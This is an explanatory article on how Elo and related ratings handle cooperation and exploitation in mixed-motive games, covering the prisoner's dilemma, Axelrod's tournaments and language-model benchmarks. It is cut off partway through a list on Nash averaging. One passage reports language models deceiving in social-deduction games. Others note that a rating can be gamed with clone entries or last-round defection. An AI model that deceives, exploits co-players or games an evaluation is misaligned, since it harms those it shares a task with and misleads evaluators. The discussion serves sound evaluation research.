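# Rating systems for cooperation and social behaviour in mixed-motive multi-agent games

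## Mixed-motive games and the Elo rating

A rating system turns a record of matches into one number per player, which allows comparisons even between players who have never met. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the best-known system, the Elo rating, for chess. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and it has since spread to football, online games and the evaluation of AI agents that learn to play games. A chess game ends in a draw or in a win for one player and a loss for the other, but many of the games on which researchers now test AI agents do not. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Joint gains are possible, but the players can lose them or one side can seize them. Examples include a shared fishery and a road full of self-driving cars from rival makers. An agent can do well in such a game by cooperating or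 by taking advantage of others who cooperate.

### Three kinds of game

Games differ in how one player's payoff changes when another's goes up. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a documentation page for people who train agents in the Unity game engine, gives the example of tennis, where the player who wins the point gets +1 and the opponent gets −1.

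Common-interest games, in which all players want the same outcome, are at the other extreme. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) describe a simple example from Melting Pot, their suite of test games. When two players meet, each earns 1 if both have collected the same colour and nothing if they have collected different colours. It doesn't matter which colour they match on. No player can profit at another's expense in such a game, but it can still be hard because the players have to settle on the same colour.

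Mixed-motive games lie between purely cooperative and purely competitive games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example. Two people, Bill and Rose, own one cap each. Bill's is blue, but he likes red better, and Rose's is red, but she likes blue better. Owning two caps would please either of them more than owning one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, yet both would be happier if they swapped than if they both kept their caps.

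### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The cap story is a prisoner's dilemma, the most studied of all mixed-motive games. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. With the usual numbers the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

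The four payoffs are conventionally called the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma (Leibo and colleagues use T = 4). A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

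A pair earns a total of 6 points from mutual cooperation, 5 when only one player defects, and 2 from mutual defection. Compared with mutual cooperation, a lone defector gains 2 points and the other player loses 3. For ratings, this counts as exploitation, which means raising one's own return by lowering a co-player's when a mutual gain was available.

Things change when the same two players meet again and again, because each can now respond to what the other did before. Three strategies cover most of what one needs to know about the repeated game. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* do what their names suggest. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Over 200 rounds the row strategy collects these totals:

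| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| **Always defect** | 1,000 | 200 | 204 |
| **Tit for tat** | 600 | 199 | 600 |

Tit for tat loses 5 points to always defect in the first round and none after that, because both defect from the second round on.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament with these payoffs and matches of 200 rounds. Tit for tat had the highest average among 14 entries and a random player, and it won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. Player writes in *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* that thousands of publications have since held it up as the best policy for bringing about cooperation. That reputation is easy to overinterpret, because a strategy's rank depends on which other strategies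 are entered. If each of the three strategies in the table plays every strategy once, itself included, always defect comes first with 1,404 points and tit for tat second with 1,399. Adding a second unconditional cooperator widens the gap to 405 points, while adding a second tit for tat instead puts tit for tat ahead of always defect.

If the players know when the game will end, defecting in the last round is safe, because nobody can retaliate. Since the last round is then settled in advance, defecting in the round before is safe too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If instead each round is followed by another with probability w, two tit for tat players expect 3/(1 − w) points each. A player who always defects against tit for tat expects 5 + w/(1 − w), which is no better once w is at least 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating expects 5/(1 −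 w²), which is no better once w reaches 2/3. No other strategy does better against tit for tat than the best of these three, so above 2/3 nobody gains by departing from tit for tat. Always defect is stable in the same sense for every value of w. The repeated game therefore has both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one a population reaches.

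### Clean Up, a dilemma that takes many steps

Cooperation is a single move in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the video-game worlds where researchers train AI agents, it takes a long series of actions that the agent first has to learn. The standard example is Clean Up, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built for five players in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Melting Pot has a seven-player version. The players move about a grid that contains an orchard and a river, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and past a certain level they stop growing. An episode starts just past that level, so somebody has to clean the river before any apples grow. Cleaning earns no reward and works only at close range, so the cleaner must leave the orchard while the others stay and pick. Players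 can also fire a beam at one another. A hit imposes a fine in the original version and removes the player for 50 time steps in Melting Pot.

Hughes and colleagues call a game of this sort a sequential social dilemma and define the term exactly. They sort the players' possible behaviours into cooperating and defecting ones, then ask what a player earns depending on how many of the others cooperate. Write C(k) for a cooperator's payoff and D(k) for a defector's when k of the other N − 1 players cooperate. In this notation the game is a dilemma under three conditions:

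- Everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect: C(N − 1) > D(0).
- Cooperating in company is better than cooperating alone: C(N − 1) > C(0).
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate ("fear"), or when many others do ("greed"), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma meets the conditions for a social dilemma, with both fear (a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating) and greed (a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating). The payoffs in Clean Up can't be worked out by hand, so Hughes and colleagues measured them. They removed some agents' ability to clean, gave the rest a small share in the group's reward to encourage cooperation, trained all the agents, and compared their rewards. They found that Clean Up also met the conditions.

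Each agent in such experiments has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action based on what the agent currently observes. A training algorithm adjusts the policy over many episodes, making actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected. The total reward that one agent collects over an episode is its return. In the Melting Pot version of Clean Up, the return is the number of apples the agent picked, so it does not show who did the cleaning. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) separately counts each agent's actions that remove waste from the river.

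Agents that learn only from their own return do badly here because cleaning brings no immediate reward, and the apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the orchard. The self-interested learners that Hughes and colleagues used as a baseline failed to find an outcome that was good for the group.

### How the Elo rating works

Take two players with ratings a and b. The expected score of the first player is

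E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

and the second player's is 1 − E. Expected score means the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. After the match the first player has an actual score s, which is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the rating changes to

new a = a + K × (s − E).

K is a constant, often 16 or 32, that sets how far a single result can move a rating. A player's rating rises when they do better than expected and falls when they do worse.

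Suppose two players are rated 2100 and 1800, a pair that Unity also uses, and K is 16. The 300-point difference gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.85. If the stronger player wins, their rating rises by 16 × 0.15, or about 2.4 points, and the opponent's falls by the same amount. A draw lowers the stronger player's rating by 5.6 points. If the weaker player wins, the stronger player's rating falls by 13.6 points to 2086.4 and the weaker player's rises to 1813.6. The stronger player's expected score in the next game is then 0.83.

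The Elo formula is a version of an older statistical model. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed that each player has a positive strength, p for one and q for the other, and that the first beats the second with probability p/(p + q). If p = 10^(a/400) and q = 10^(b/400), this probability is the Elo formula, so an advantage of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Statisticians usually fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the matches at once, by finding the strengths that make the whole record most probable, while Elo fits it one match at a time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) explain the connection in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. The loss −s log E − (1 − s) log(1 − E) measures the error of a prediction, and is large when the formula gave a low probability to what happened. The slope of this loss with respect to a is proportional to E − s, so a small step downhill adds a multiple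 of s − E to the rating, which is the Elo update with K as the multiplier.

Balduzzi and colleagues also show that, when every pair of players counts equally, the ratings stop changing once each player's predicted total score against the whole field equals their actual total. The ratings therefore depend on each player's total score and not on which opponents they scored against, so very different tables of results can produce the same ratings.

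Two further properties follow from the formulas. First, predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating changes no prediction. A rating of 2000 in one pool of players therefore has no fixed relation to a rating of 2000 in another. Second, one side gains exactly what the other loses, provided both sides have the same K and their actual scores sum to 1. This is because the two updates add up to K times the difference between the sum of the actual scores and the sum of the expected scores, and the expected scores always sum to 1. Chess does not always use the same K for both players. The world federation uses 40 for newcomers and 10 for players who have reached 2400, so some games change the total number of points.

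### What the formulas assume

Most of Elo's assumptions are easy to overlook in chess because they hold there naturally. Each match must have two sides, and each side must receive a result between 0 and 1, with the two results summing to 1. Clean Up has seven players, so applying Elo to it requires first splitting each episode into pairwise comparisons.

The remaining assumption is that skill can be measured on a single scale. If A beats B at odds of ten to one, and B beats C at the same odds, the ratings put A 800 points above C and predict odds of a hundred to one. They cannot represent C being unusually strong against A in particular. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, because each move beats one of the other two and loses to the other. All three moves get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest every time.

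### Why machine-learning researchers use it

Unity gives the practical reason, which is that an agent's return in a competitive game depends on how good its opponent is, so it may be a poor measure of whether training is working. The problem is worst in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself. In a zero-sum game, the average return of two copies is zero throughout training, however much both improve, but a rating against a pool of other players, such as saved earlier versions of the agent, can still rise. Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that agents far beyond human level can only be measured against other agents.

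For mixed-motive games I think this argument is weaker.

When the players of Clean Up learn to clean the river, the group goes from collecting no apples to collecting many, and the sum of their returns shows the improvement directly. But a single agent's return is hard to interpret because it depends on who else is cleaning, so a measure that accounts for the co-players would still be useful. Unity presents Elo as a method for zero-sum games, but Leibo and colleagues used it more widely. They published two sets of Elo scores, one for the competitive games in their suite and one for all the others, including Clean Up.

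In chess, a high rating means that a player tends to beat the others in the pool, which is the player's goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can earn a total of 6, 5 or 2 points, depending on whether each cooperates or defects, but the two scores in an Elo update always add up to 1. It is therefore unclear what an Elo rating measures when both players can gain.

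## What counts as a win when both players can gain

To use Elo on the prisoner's dilemma, an evaluator first has to turn payoffs into wins, losses and draws. There are two ways to do this. In a *head-to-head comparison*, two agents play each other, and the one with the higher return wins. In a *parallel comparison*, two agents each play the same game with the same co-player, and the one with the higher return wins, so the two never have to play each other.

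In a zero-sum game, both comparisons favour the same play because a player can raise its own return only by lowering the opponent's. In a mixed-motive game, the two comparisons can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Head-to-head comparisons

In a group of five agents, one always defects, one always cooperates and three play tit for tat. Each pair plays one match of ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The defector beats the cooperator 50 to 0, and it beats each tit for tat agent 14 to 9 because it wins the first round. Nobody defects in the other six matches, which all end 30 to 30.

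Suppose every agent starts at 1500, K is 32, and the ratings change once, after all ten matches. Every expected score is then 1/2, so a win adds 16 points, a loss subtracts 16, and a draw changes nothing. Always defect wins four matches and rises to 1564, while each of the others loses one and drops to 1484.

| | Total return | Head-to-head rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat (each)** | 99 | 1484 |
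| **Always defect** | 92 | 1564 |
| **Always cooperate** | 90 | 1484 |

Tit for tat collected the most points but shares the lowest rating. Repeating the same ten matches makes this worse, moving always defect to about 1613 and the others to about 1472. The ratings never settle, because no finite rating gap corresponds to one agent winning every time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a head-to-head Elo rating measures who defects more. When both players make the same move, their totals grow by the same amount. When only one defects, the defector gains 5 points on the other. The winning margin is therefore 5 times the difference between their numbers of defections, and whoever defected more often wins the match. Tit for tat cannot win, because each of its defections answers an earlier one by the opponent, while always defect cannot lose.

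By the same argument, tit for tat can fall behind by at most one defection, which is 5 points however long the match. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) calls such a strategy "essentially unbeatable", meaning that no opponent can finish ahead by more than the largest payoff gap of a single round. The 14–9 defeats in the example are therefore the worst tit for tat can suffer, yet Elo counts each of them as a full loss, the same as the 50–0 defeat of always cooperate.

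Scoring the margin of victory narrows the rating gaps but still leaves always defect in first place. *To be a fast adaptive learner* (2021) scores the margin in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a related game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Its measure is the agent's average return minus the opponent's over matches of 50 rounds, so a 50–0 win counts ten times as much as a 14–9 win. For Elo, one can use each player's share of the points in the match. Always defect then scores 1 against always cooperate and 14/23, or 0.61, against each tit for tat. After one update, always defect is rated 1526, each tit for tat 1497 and always cooperate 1484, so tit for tat has moved ahead of always cooperate.

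Scoring matches by margin also cannot distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection. Two unconditional cooperators draw 30–30, and two unconditional defectors draw 10–10. Any rule that treats the two sides alike and makes their scores sum to 1 must give each side 1/2 for a draw, however high or low the returns. Replacing a group of unconditional cooperators with unconditional defectors therefore leaves every rating at 1500, while social welfare, the sum of the returns, falls by two thirds.

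### Parallel comparisons

A parallel comparison can register that loss, because it sets an agent's return against what another agent achieved in the same place. Here are always defect and tit for tat, each with the same three co-players:

| Co-player | Always defect collects | Tit for tat collects |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 50 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 10 | 9 |
| **Tit for tat** | 14 | 30 |

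Always defect wins two comparisons out of three. Elo ratings that fit this record put it 120 points ahead, since odds of two to one correspond to 400 × log₁₀ 2. Now add two more tit for tat co-players. Tit for tat wins three comparisons out of five and leads by 70 points. Neither agent has changed its behaviour, and the evaluator has only added duplicates of a co-player already in the test. (A rating that such copies cannot move is called clone-invariant.)

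Counting wins also ignores the size of each win. Always defect scores one point more than tit for tat with the defecting co-player, but 16 fewer with the reciprocating one. With five defecting co-players and one tit for tat, always defect wins five of the six comparisons but collects 64 points in total, against 75 for tit for tat. Averaging the returns accounts for these margins, but the result still depends on the mix of co-players. With the original three, always defect also leads on total return, by 74 to 69. Adding another tit for tat co-player puts it behind, by 88 to 99, although each strategy then wins two comparisons.

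The five-agent example allows the two methods to be tried on identical data. To compare two agents in parallel, look only at the co-players that both of them met. Always defect and always cooperate both met the three tit for tats, where always defect got 14 each time and always cooperate got 30, so always cooperate wins all three comparisons. Always defect also loses to each tit for tat, by two comparisons to one. A single update with K = 32 gives these ratings:

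| | Head-to-head rating | Parallel rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat (each)** | 1484 | 1532 |
| **Always cooperate** | 1484 | 1500 |
| **Always defect** | 1564 | 1404 |

Each agent has twelve parallel comparisons but only four matches, so the two columns can be compared by the order of the agents but not by the size of the gaps between them. Always defect drops from first to last, although no new matches were played.

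Strategies written by language models show the same reversal. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude. They collected 25 strategies for each attitude, model and style of prompt, turned them into Python programs and ran matches of 1,000 rounds. In one style of prompt, the model criticised its first draft and then rewrote it. These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies with that prompt:

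| | With aggressive | With cooperative | With neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive strategies** | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.63 |
| **Cooperative strategies** | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

When an aggressive strategy met a cooperative one, the aggressive one narrowly won head to head, averaging 2.57 to 2.53. But each column of the table is a parallel comparison, in which the strategies face the same kind of co-player, and the cooperative strategies scored higher in all three. Without the self-criticism step, the kind of co-player mattered more. Aggressive strategies did better with aggressive co-players, scoring 1.81 to the cooperative strategies' 1.55, while cooperative strategies still did better with the other two kinds. Both models are from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. Willis and colleagues also noticed that Claude's strategies often kept a head-to-head score, comparing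 their running total with the opponent's before choosing a move.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod ranked the entries to his tournaments by their average payoff across all matches, including a match against a copy of themselves. Tit for tat came first by this measure, but it could not have done so if he had counted matches won, because it can never score more than its opponent. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies and 200 rounds per match, in which tit for tat never beat an opponent. It also never won the tournament, although it had won Axelrod's.

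Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin reran Axelrod's first tournament in 2012 with new entries and recorded both measures. The new entries included *zero-determinant* strategies, which can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs. One of them, Extort-2, forces its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be twice its opponent's. Against an unconditional cooperator, Extort-2 averages 3.5 points a round and the cooperator averages 2.25. When two copies of Extort-2 meet, each surplus must be twice the other, which is possible only if both are zero, so both copies average 1 point.

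*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) summarises the results. Always defect won the most matches and Extort-2 the second most, but they came last and second to last on average payoff. The highest average went to ZDGTFT-2, a zero-determinant strategy that leaves the opponent the larger share of the surplus, and it won no matches. A head-to-head rating would therefore have nearly reversed the ranking by average payoff. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) explains why aggressive strategies rank so low on average payoff: they slightly outscore tit for tat when they play it, but earn very little against one another.

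In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) replayed the tournament to test how solid tit for tat's victory was. The program that ran the original is lost, but the strategies survive as Fortran code, which they made run on modern machines without rewriting it. The 63 strategies included a random player, and each pair played five matches, of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. Axelrod had listed only four of these lengths, and Knight and colleagues inferred the 156 from the average he reported. They repeated the whole tournament 25,000 times because some strategies make random choices.

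Tit for tat again had the highest average, 2.88 points a round, and came first in about 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's related but more elaborate strategy, third in the original ranking, came first in about 31%. Axelrod ran his tournament once, so different random draws could well have produced a different winner and perhaps changed the research that followed. The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, dropped to twelfth. Knight and colleagues had found and corrected a bug in its code, and it is unclear whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

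The field was also unusually cooperative. Strategies cooperated in 75% of their moves, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that would work well with tit for tat. Knight and colleagues then added newer strategies from a modern library. Tit for tat still won about 85% of the enlarged tournaments when they added one strategy at a time, and about 61% when they added three at a time. But when they added all 209 at once, the best of the original strategies was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Most of the top places went to strategies that a computer had trained for the task. These cooperated with one another and appear to have exploited the weaker entries. The overall winner cooperated in 76% of its moves, compared with 92% for tit for tat in the original field.

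Mistakes had a similar effect. With a 1% chance that any move is flipped, cooperation among the original 63 fell to 65%, and the winner cooperated slightly less. Borufsen's strategy came only tenth, but ahead of tit for tat.

Average payoff never ranked an unconditional defector first in these tournaments, so it avoided the worst fault of head-to-head scoring. But it rewards whatever earns well against the other entries, including exploiting those that can be exploited, rather than cooperation as such.

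### Elo ratings for language models

Researchers who test language models on games have made this choice in different ways. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets models against one another in ten games, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, a sealed-bid auction, a negotiation over fruit and vegetables, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its Elo ratings start at 1500 and use K = 20. The paper presents Elo as a measure for zero-sum games, but one of the five games for which it publishes ratings is the auction, which it classifies as not zero-sum. The higher bidder in the auction pays its own bid. If both bid low, whichever of them gets the item makes more profit, so they have a common interest in restraint. The winner scores 1 whether its profit is large or small.

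For the prisoner's dilemma and the negotiation, Duan and colleagues use another measure, the *normalised relative advantage*. It is the difference between the model's total reward and the opponent's, divided by their sum. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value is supposed to mean that the model is better than its opponent. In the ten-round example, always defect would get 1 against always cooperate and 5/23, or 0.22, against tit for tat. Matches that end 30–30 and 10–10 both give zero. This is a head-to-head comparison with margins, and it has the faults described above. The prompt for every game also describes the model as an agent that makes decisions "to beat the user", so a model that cooperates to increase its own reward is not quite following the prompt.

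Duan and colleagues also report *regret*, the amount by which another move would have improved a player's outcome. In their formula for the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always has a regret of 0. Cooperating has a regret of 1 if the other player defects and 2 if the other cooperates, which fits the usual payoffs (1 − 0 and 5 − 3). Mutual cooperation therefore has the highest regret, even though it is the best outcome for the pair. CodeLlama did better than GPT-4 on this measure, and Duan and colleagues found from reading the games that GPT-4 had cooperated more. The formula scores each round separately, so it leaves out retaliation. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in the next.

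In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) rate eight language models by comparing their scores both head-to-head, within a match, and in what they call parallel games, where two models separately play the same game with the same opponents. The models played 928 matches of five games, with two to five players each. In one game the players share a resource that they can exhaust, and in another they must agree on a time slot although each prefers a different one. Before each move, the models exchange private messages and predict what the others will do.

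One reason to include parallel games is to detect a *spoiler*, a player that drags down everyone's score. For example, a player might empty the shared resource in the first round, leaving everyone with about the same small return. The spoiler does not do noticeably worse than the others in that match, so the damage shows only in comparison with what another model achieved in its place. Parallel games also allow comparisons between models that rarely or never met.

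GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1603, and Mistral Small had the lowest, 1420. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 183 points lower will outscore its opponent 26% of the time, and Mistral Small outscored GPT-5 in about a quarter of cases. More generally, the ratings predicted which of two models would score better with an accuracy measure of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding separate adjustments for each game raised this only to 0.69. The models therefore seem to differ in some general way, but it is less clear what the difference is, because the ratings combine both kinds of comparison. In the five-agent example, one kind ranks an agent first and the other ranks the same agent last, so an average of the two would depend on how many comparisons of each kind were included.

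### Ratings by role

Some games raise a further difficulty because they give the players different jobs. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 negotiations among fifteen language-model agents. One agent, the holder, has 100 dollars and instructions to keep as much as it reasonably can. The other, the requester, has up to ten turns to try to raise money for a cause. Sadab and colleagues call the game zero-sum, which is true in dollars, so it suits Elo better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

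The game also heavily favours holders, who won 873 games to the requesters' 149. Another 27 games ended with exactly 50 dollars changing hands, so the dividing line is evidently half of the money. Because of this imbalance, Sadab and colleagues keep separate Elo ratings for each role, and also for two versions of the appeal (one on behalf of a single named person, the other for a group in a humanitarian crisis). A single rating per agent would have combined two nearly unrelated abilities. An agent's win rate as a requester had no clear relation to its win rate as a holder, with a correlation of 0.14, which chance could easily produce among fifteen agents. The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the requester's for 2%.

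The ratings identify the winner with 90.0% accuracy on the same games used to compute them, but always picking the holder would be right in 83% of the games, or 85% without the ties. The variation in results with the rating gap is more informative. When Sadab and colleagues sorted the games into five equal groups by the gap between the requester's and the holder's rating, requesters won none of the games in the bottom group and 54% of those in the top group. The gap also had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of the money transferred. These figures measure how well the ratings summarise games already played, and would probably be lower on new games.

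Even here, where a win has a clear meaning, the rating misses part of what matters to the holder's owner:

| Agent as holder | Games won | Share of money given away | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 100% | 1.9% | 1714 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 98.6% | 10.8% | 1708 |
| **Grok-4.1-Fast** | 100% | 0.0% | 1707 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 88.6% | 12.0% | 1664 |
| **Claude-Opus-4.6** | 85.7% | 30.2% | 1638 |

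Giving 49 dollars counts as a win for the holder, and giving 51 counts as a loss. Grok-4.1-Fast gave away nothing and is rated one point below Gemini-2.5-Flash, which gave away more than a tenth of its money. Claude-Opus-4.6 gave away two and a half times as much as GPT-5.4, but their ratings differ by only 26 points. Technical failures also affect the ratings. In 35 games, Qwen3-8B's requests failed to go through on the first turn, and the holder was credited with a win. Qwen3-8B has the lowest requester rating of the fifteen agents. Sadab and colleagues use the ratings only to sort tables and summarise results, and base none of their statistical tests on them, which seems appropriate.

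Ratings by role also appear in social-deduction games, where a few players must hide their identity. In Among Us, the impostors win by reducing the crew until the two sides are equal in number, and the crew wins by finishing its tasks or voting out every impostor. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that used a "Deception Elo" and found that models trained to reason at length are often better at producing deception than at detecting it. The two sides have opposed aims and the members of each side win or lose together, so each game has a definite winning side that can be used to calculate Elo ratings.

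If such a score comes from games won, it does not measure deception alone, because it also rises when an impostor plans its moves well or when the crew is gullible. It also has no fixed zero. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that in Werewolf Arena, a test in which language models play a similar game, the models' ratings are relative to one another, so they do not show how well any of them deceives compared with a person. *Hidden in Plain Text* instead has a language model read transcripts of human games and of games between models and guess who the hidden players are. The accuracy of the guesses puts humans and models on a common scale.

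### The case for an agent's own return

Arguably, these difficulties come from comparing agents at all, and an agent's own return is the right measure even of its social ability. Shoresh and colleagues take roughly this view. They define social intelligence as the ability to achieve one's objectives in mixed company, and they draw on the "reward is enough" hypothesis that pursuing reward is enough to produce such abilities. On this account, honesty and cooperation need no separate credit, because when players meet repeatedly and respond to what others did, decent behaviour brings more reward, so an agent that is good at collecting reward will learn it. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the simplest case, in which the best response to tit for tat is always to cooperate, since the strategy is easy to recognise and responds in kind.

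In the five-agent example, which includes three tit for tats, the argument narrowly succeeds. Each tit for tat collects 99 points and always defect collects 92, so ranking by own return puts tit for tat first, whereas the head-to-head rating put always defect first. If one tit for tat is removed, however, always defect leads by 78 to 69. With only two tit for tats, it finishes exactly 9 points ahead whether the matches last ten rounds or a thousand, because the extra points it gains from the unconditional cooperator grow as fast as those it forgoes with the two tit for tats.

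The simulations of Willis and colleagues show the same dependence over time. They started with twelve players, let them play, and repeatedly replaced a random player with a copy of another, copying successful players more often. With ChatGPT-4o's strategies and the basic prompt, populations that started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players became entirely aggressive in 14% of runs. When two thirds of the players started out aggressive, this happened in 66% of runs, as would be expected if aggression gave no advantage or disadvantage.

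The argument also fails when the players know which round is the last. In a ten-round match against tit for tat, an agent that cooperates nine times and then defects gets 32 points instead of 30. If this agent replaces always defect in the group of five, it gets 128 points and each of the others gets 117, so it comes first on own return and in both kinds of comparison. Axelrod removed this opportunity in his second tournament by keeping the length of the matches secret, but an evaluator who publishes the length of an episode restores it.

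An agent's own return also depends on what it lets others do to it. Always cooperate finished with 90 points and always defect with 92, so the two are nearly equal by this measure. But the four opponents of always defect earned a combined 27 points in their matches against it, while the four opponents of always cooperate earned 140. An agent's owner may reasonably care only about the agent's own score, but the opponents' scores matter more to anyone who has to share a fishery or a road with it.

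## Ratings that handle cycles, copies and many players

Elo has faults even in games where winning is clearly defined. Most research on better rating systems has tried to fix these faults, and some of the newer methods can also use the payoffs of a mixed-motive game without converting them into wins. Whether cooperators rank above exploiters depends on the method.

### What goes wrong with Elo

Elo cannot represent an *intransitive* cycle, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities if and only if, for every three agents, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. A win with probability p has log-odds of log(p/(1 − p)). If each agent in the cycle beats the next 99% of the time, the three log-odds are 4.6 each and add up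 to 13.8, so no set of Elo ratings fits.

Copies of an agent also distort the ratings. If someone enters a second copy of C, B nearly always beats two of its three opponents, while A nearly always loses to two of its three. Elo ratings fitted to these results put B about 180 points above A, although A still beats B 99% of the time. An entrant could exploit this by submitting copies of an agent that its own agent beats.

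Elo also requires an evaluator to split a game with many players into pairwise comparisons, which discards the size of the gains and the combination of players that produced them.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues handle cycles by giving each agent some extra numbers. In the simplest version, agent i has an ordinary rating r_i and a point (x_i, y_i) in the plane. The predicted probability that i beats j is

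σ(r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Without the x and y terms, this is the Elo formula, with ratings in units of about 174 points. The extra terms change sign when i and j swap places, so the two probabilities still sum to 1. They can also describe a cycle. If rock, paper and scissors sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 2, the formula gives each a 97% chance of beating one of the others and a 97% chance of losing to the other. More complicated patterns need more pairs of numbers.

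Balduzzi and colleagues tried the formula on eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo and another program called Zen. Three of the eight form a cycle:

| | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network** | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| **AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen** | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| **Zen beats AlphaGo with value network** | 60% | 42% | 55% |

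Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of these pairings, and the extended formula picks the right one in all three. Over all eight programs, a measure of the total error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.35. Some improvement was to be expected, because the extended formula has three adjustable numbers per program instead of one.

In later use the method has often done worse than ordinary Elo. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, attributes this largely to a feedback loop in the update rule. After each game, the rule moves an agent's point by an amount proportional to the opponent's distance from the origin, so points near the origin barely move and distant points can jump. In one simulation, two players start near the origin, one wins 60% of the time, and the learning rate (which plays the role of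 K) is 0.9. Each win by the stronger player multiplies both distances by about 1.45, and each loss multiplies them by about 0.55. Over ten games with six wins, the distances therefore shrink by about 15%, and the prediction drifts towards 50% even though the stronger player still wins 60% of the time.

The simulation is an extreme case, with a very high learning rate of 0.9 and without the ordinary ratings r, which could represent a 60% advantage by themselves. Lower learning rates can avoid the loop when there are more than two players. The guide states that its results hold with r included, but in this example that seems true only of the loop, not the bad prediction. The guide's remedy is to divide each step by the square root of the sum of the two squared distances.

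The guide also explains why the points are hard to interpret. Rotating all of them by the same angle changes no prediction, so two analysts can fit the same games and get different points. An agent's point has no meaning by itself. The method only predicts results more accurately and doesn't rank the agents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it would correctly predict that "always defect" beats "tit for tat" head to head.

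### Nash averaging

A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly a random mixture, such that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses an equilibrium to decide how much each opponent should count. Imagine two managers who each choose an agent to send into a match, and who each want the best possible odds. Their contest is a meta-game, a game whose strategies are whole agents. The ratings follow in three steps:

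1. Make a table in which A_ij is the log-odds that agent i beats agent j.
2. Treat the table as the payoffs of a zero-sum game between the managers, and find its equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly, known as the maximum-entropy equilibrium.
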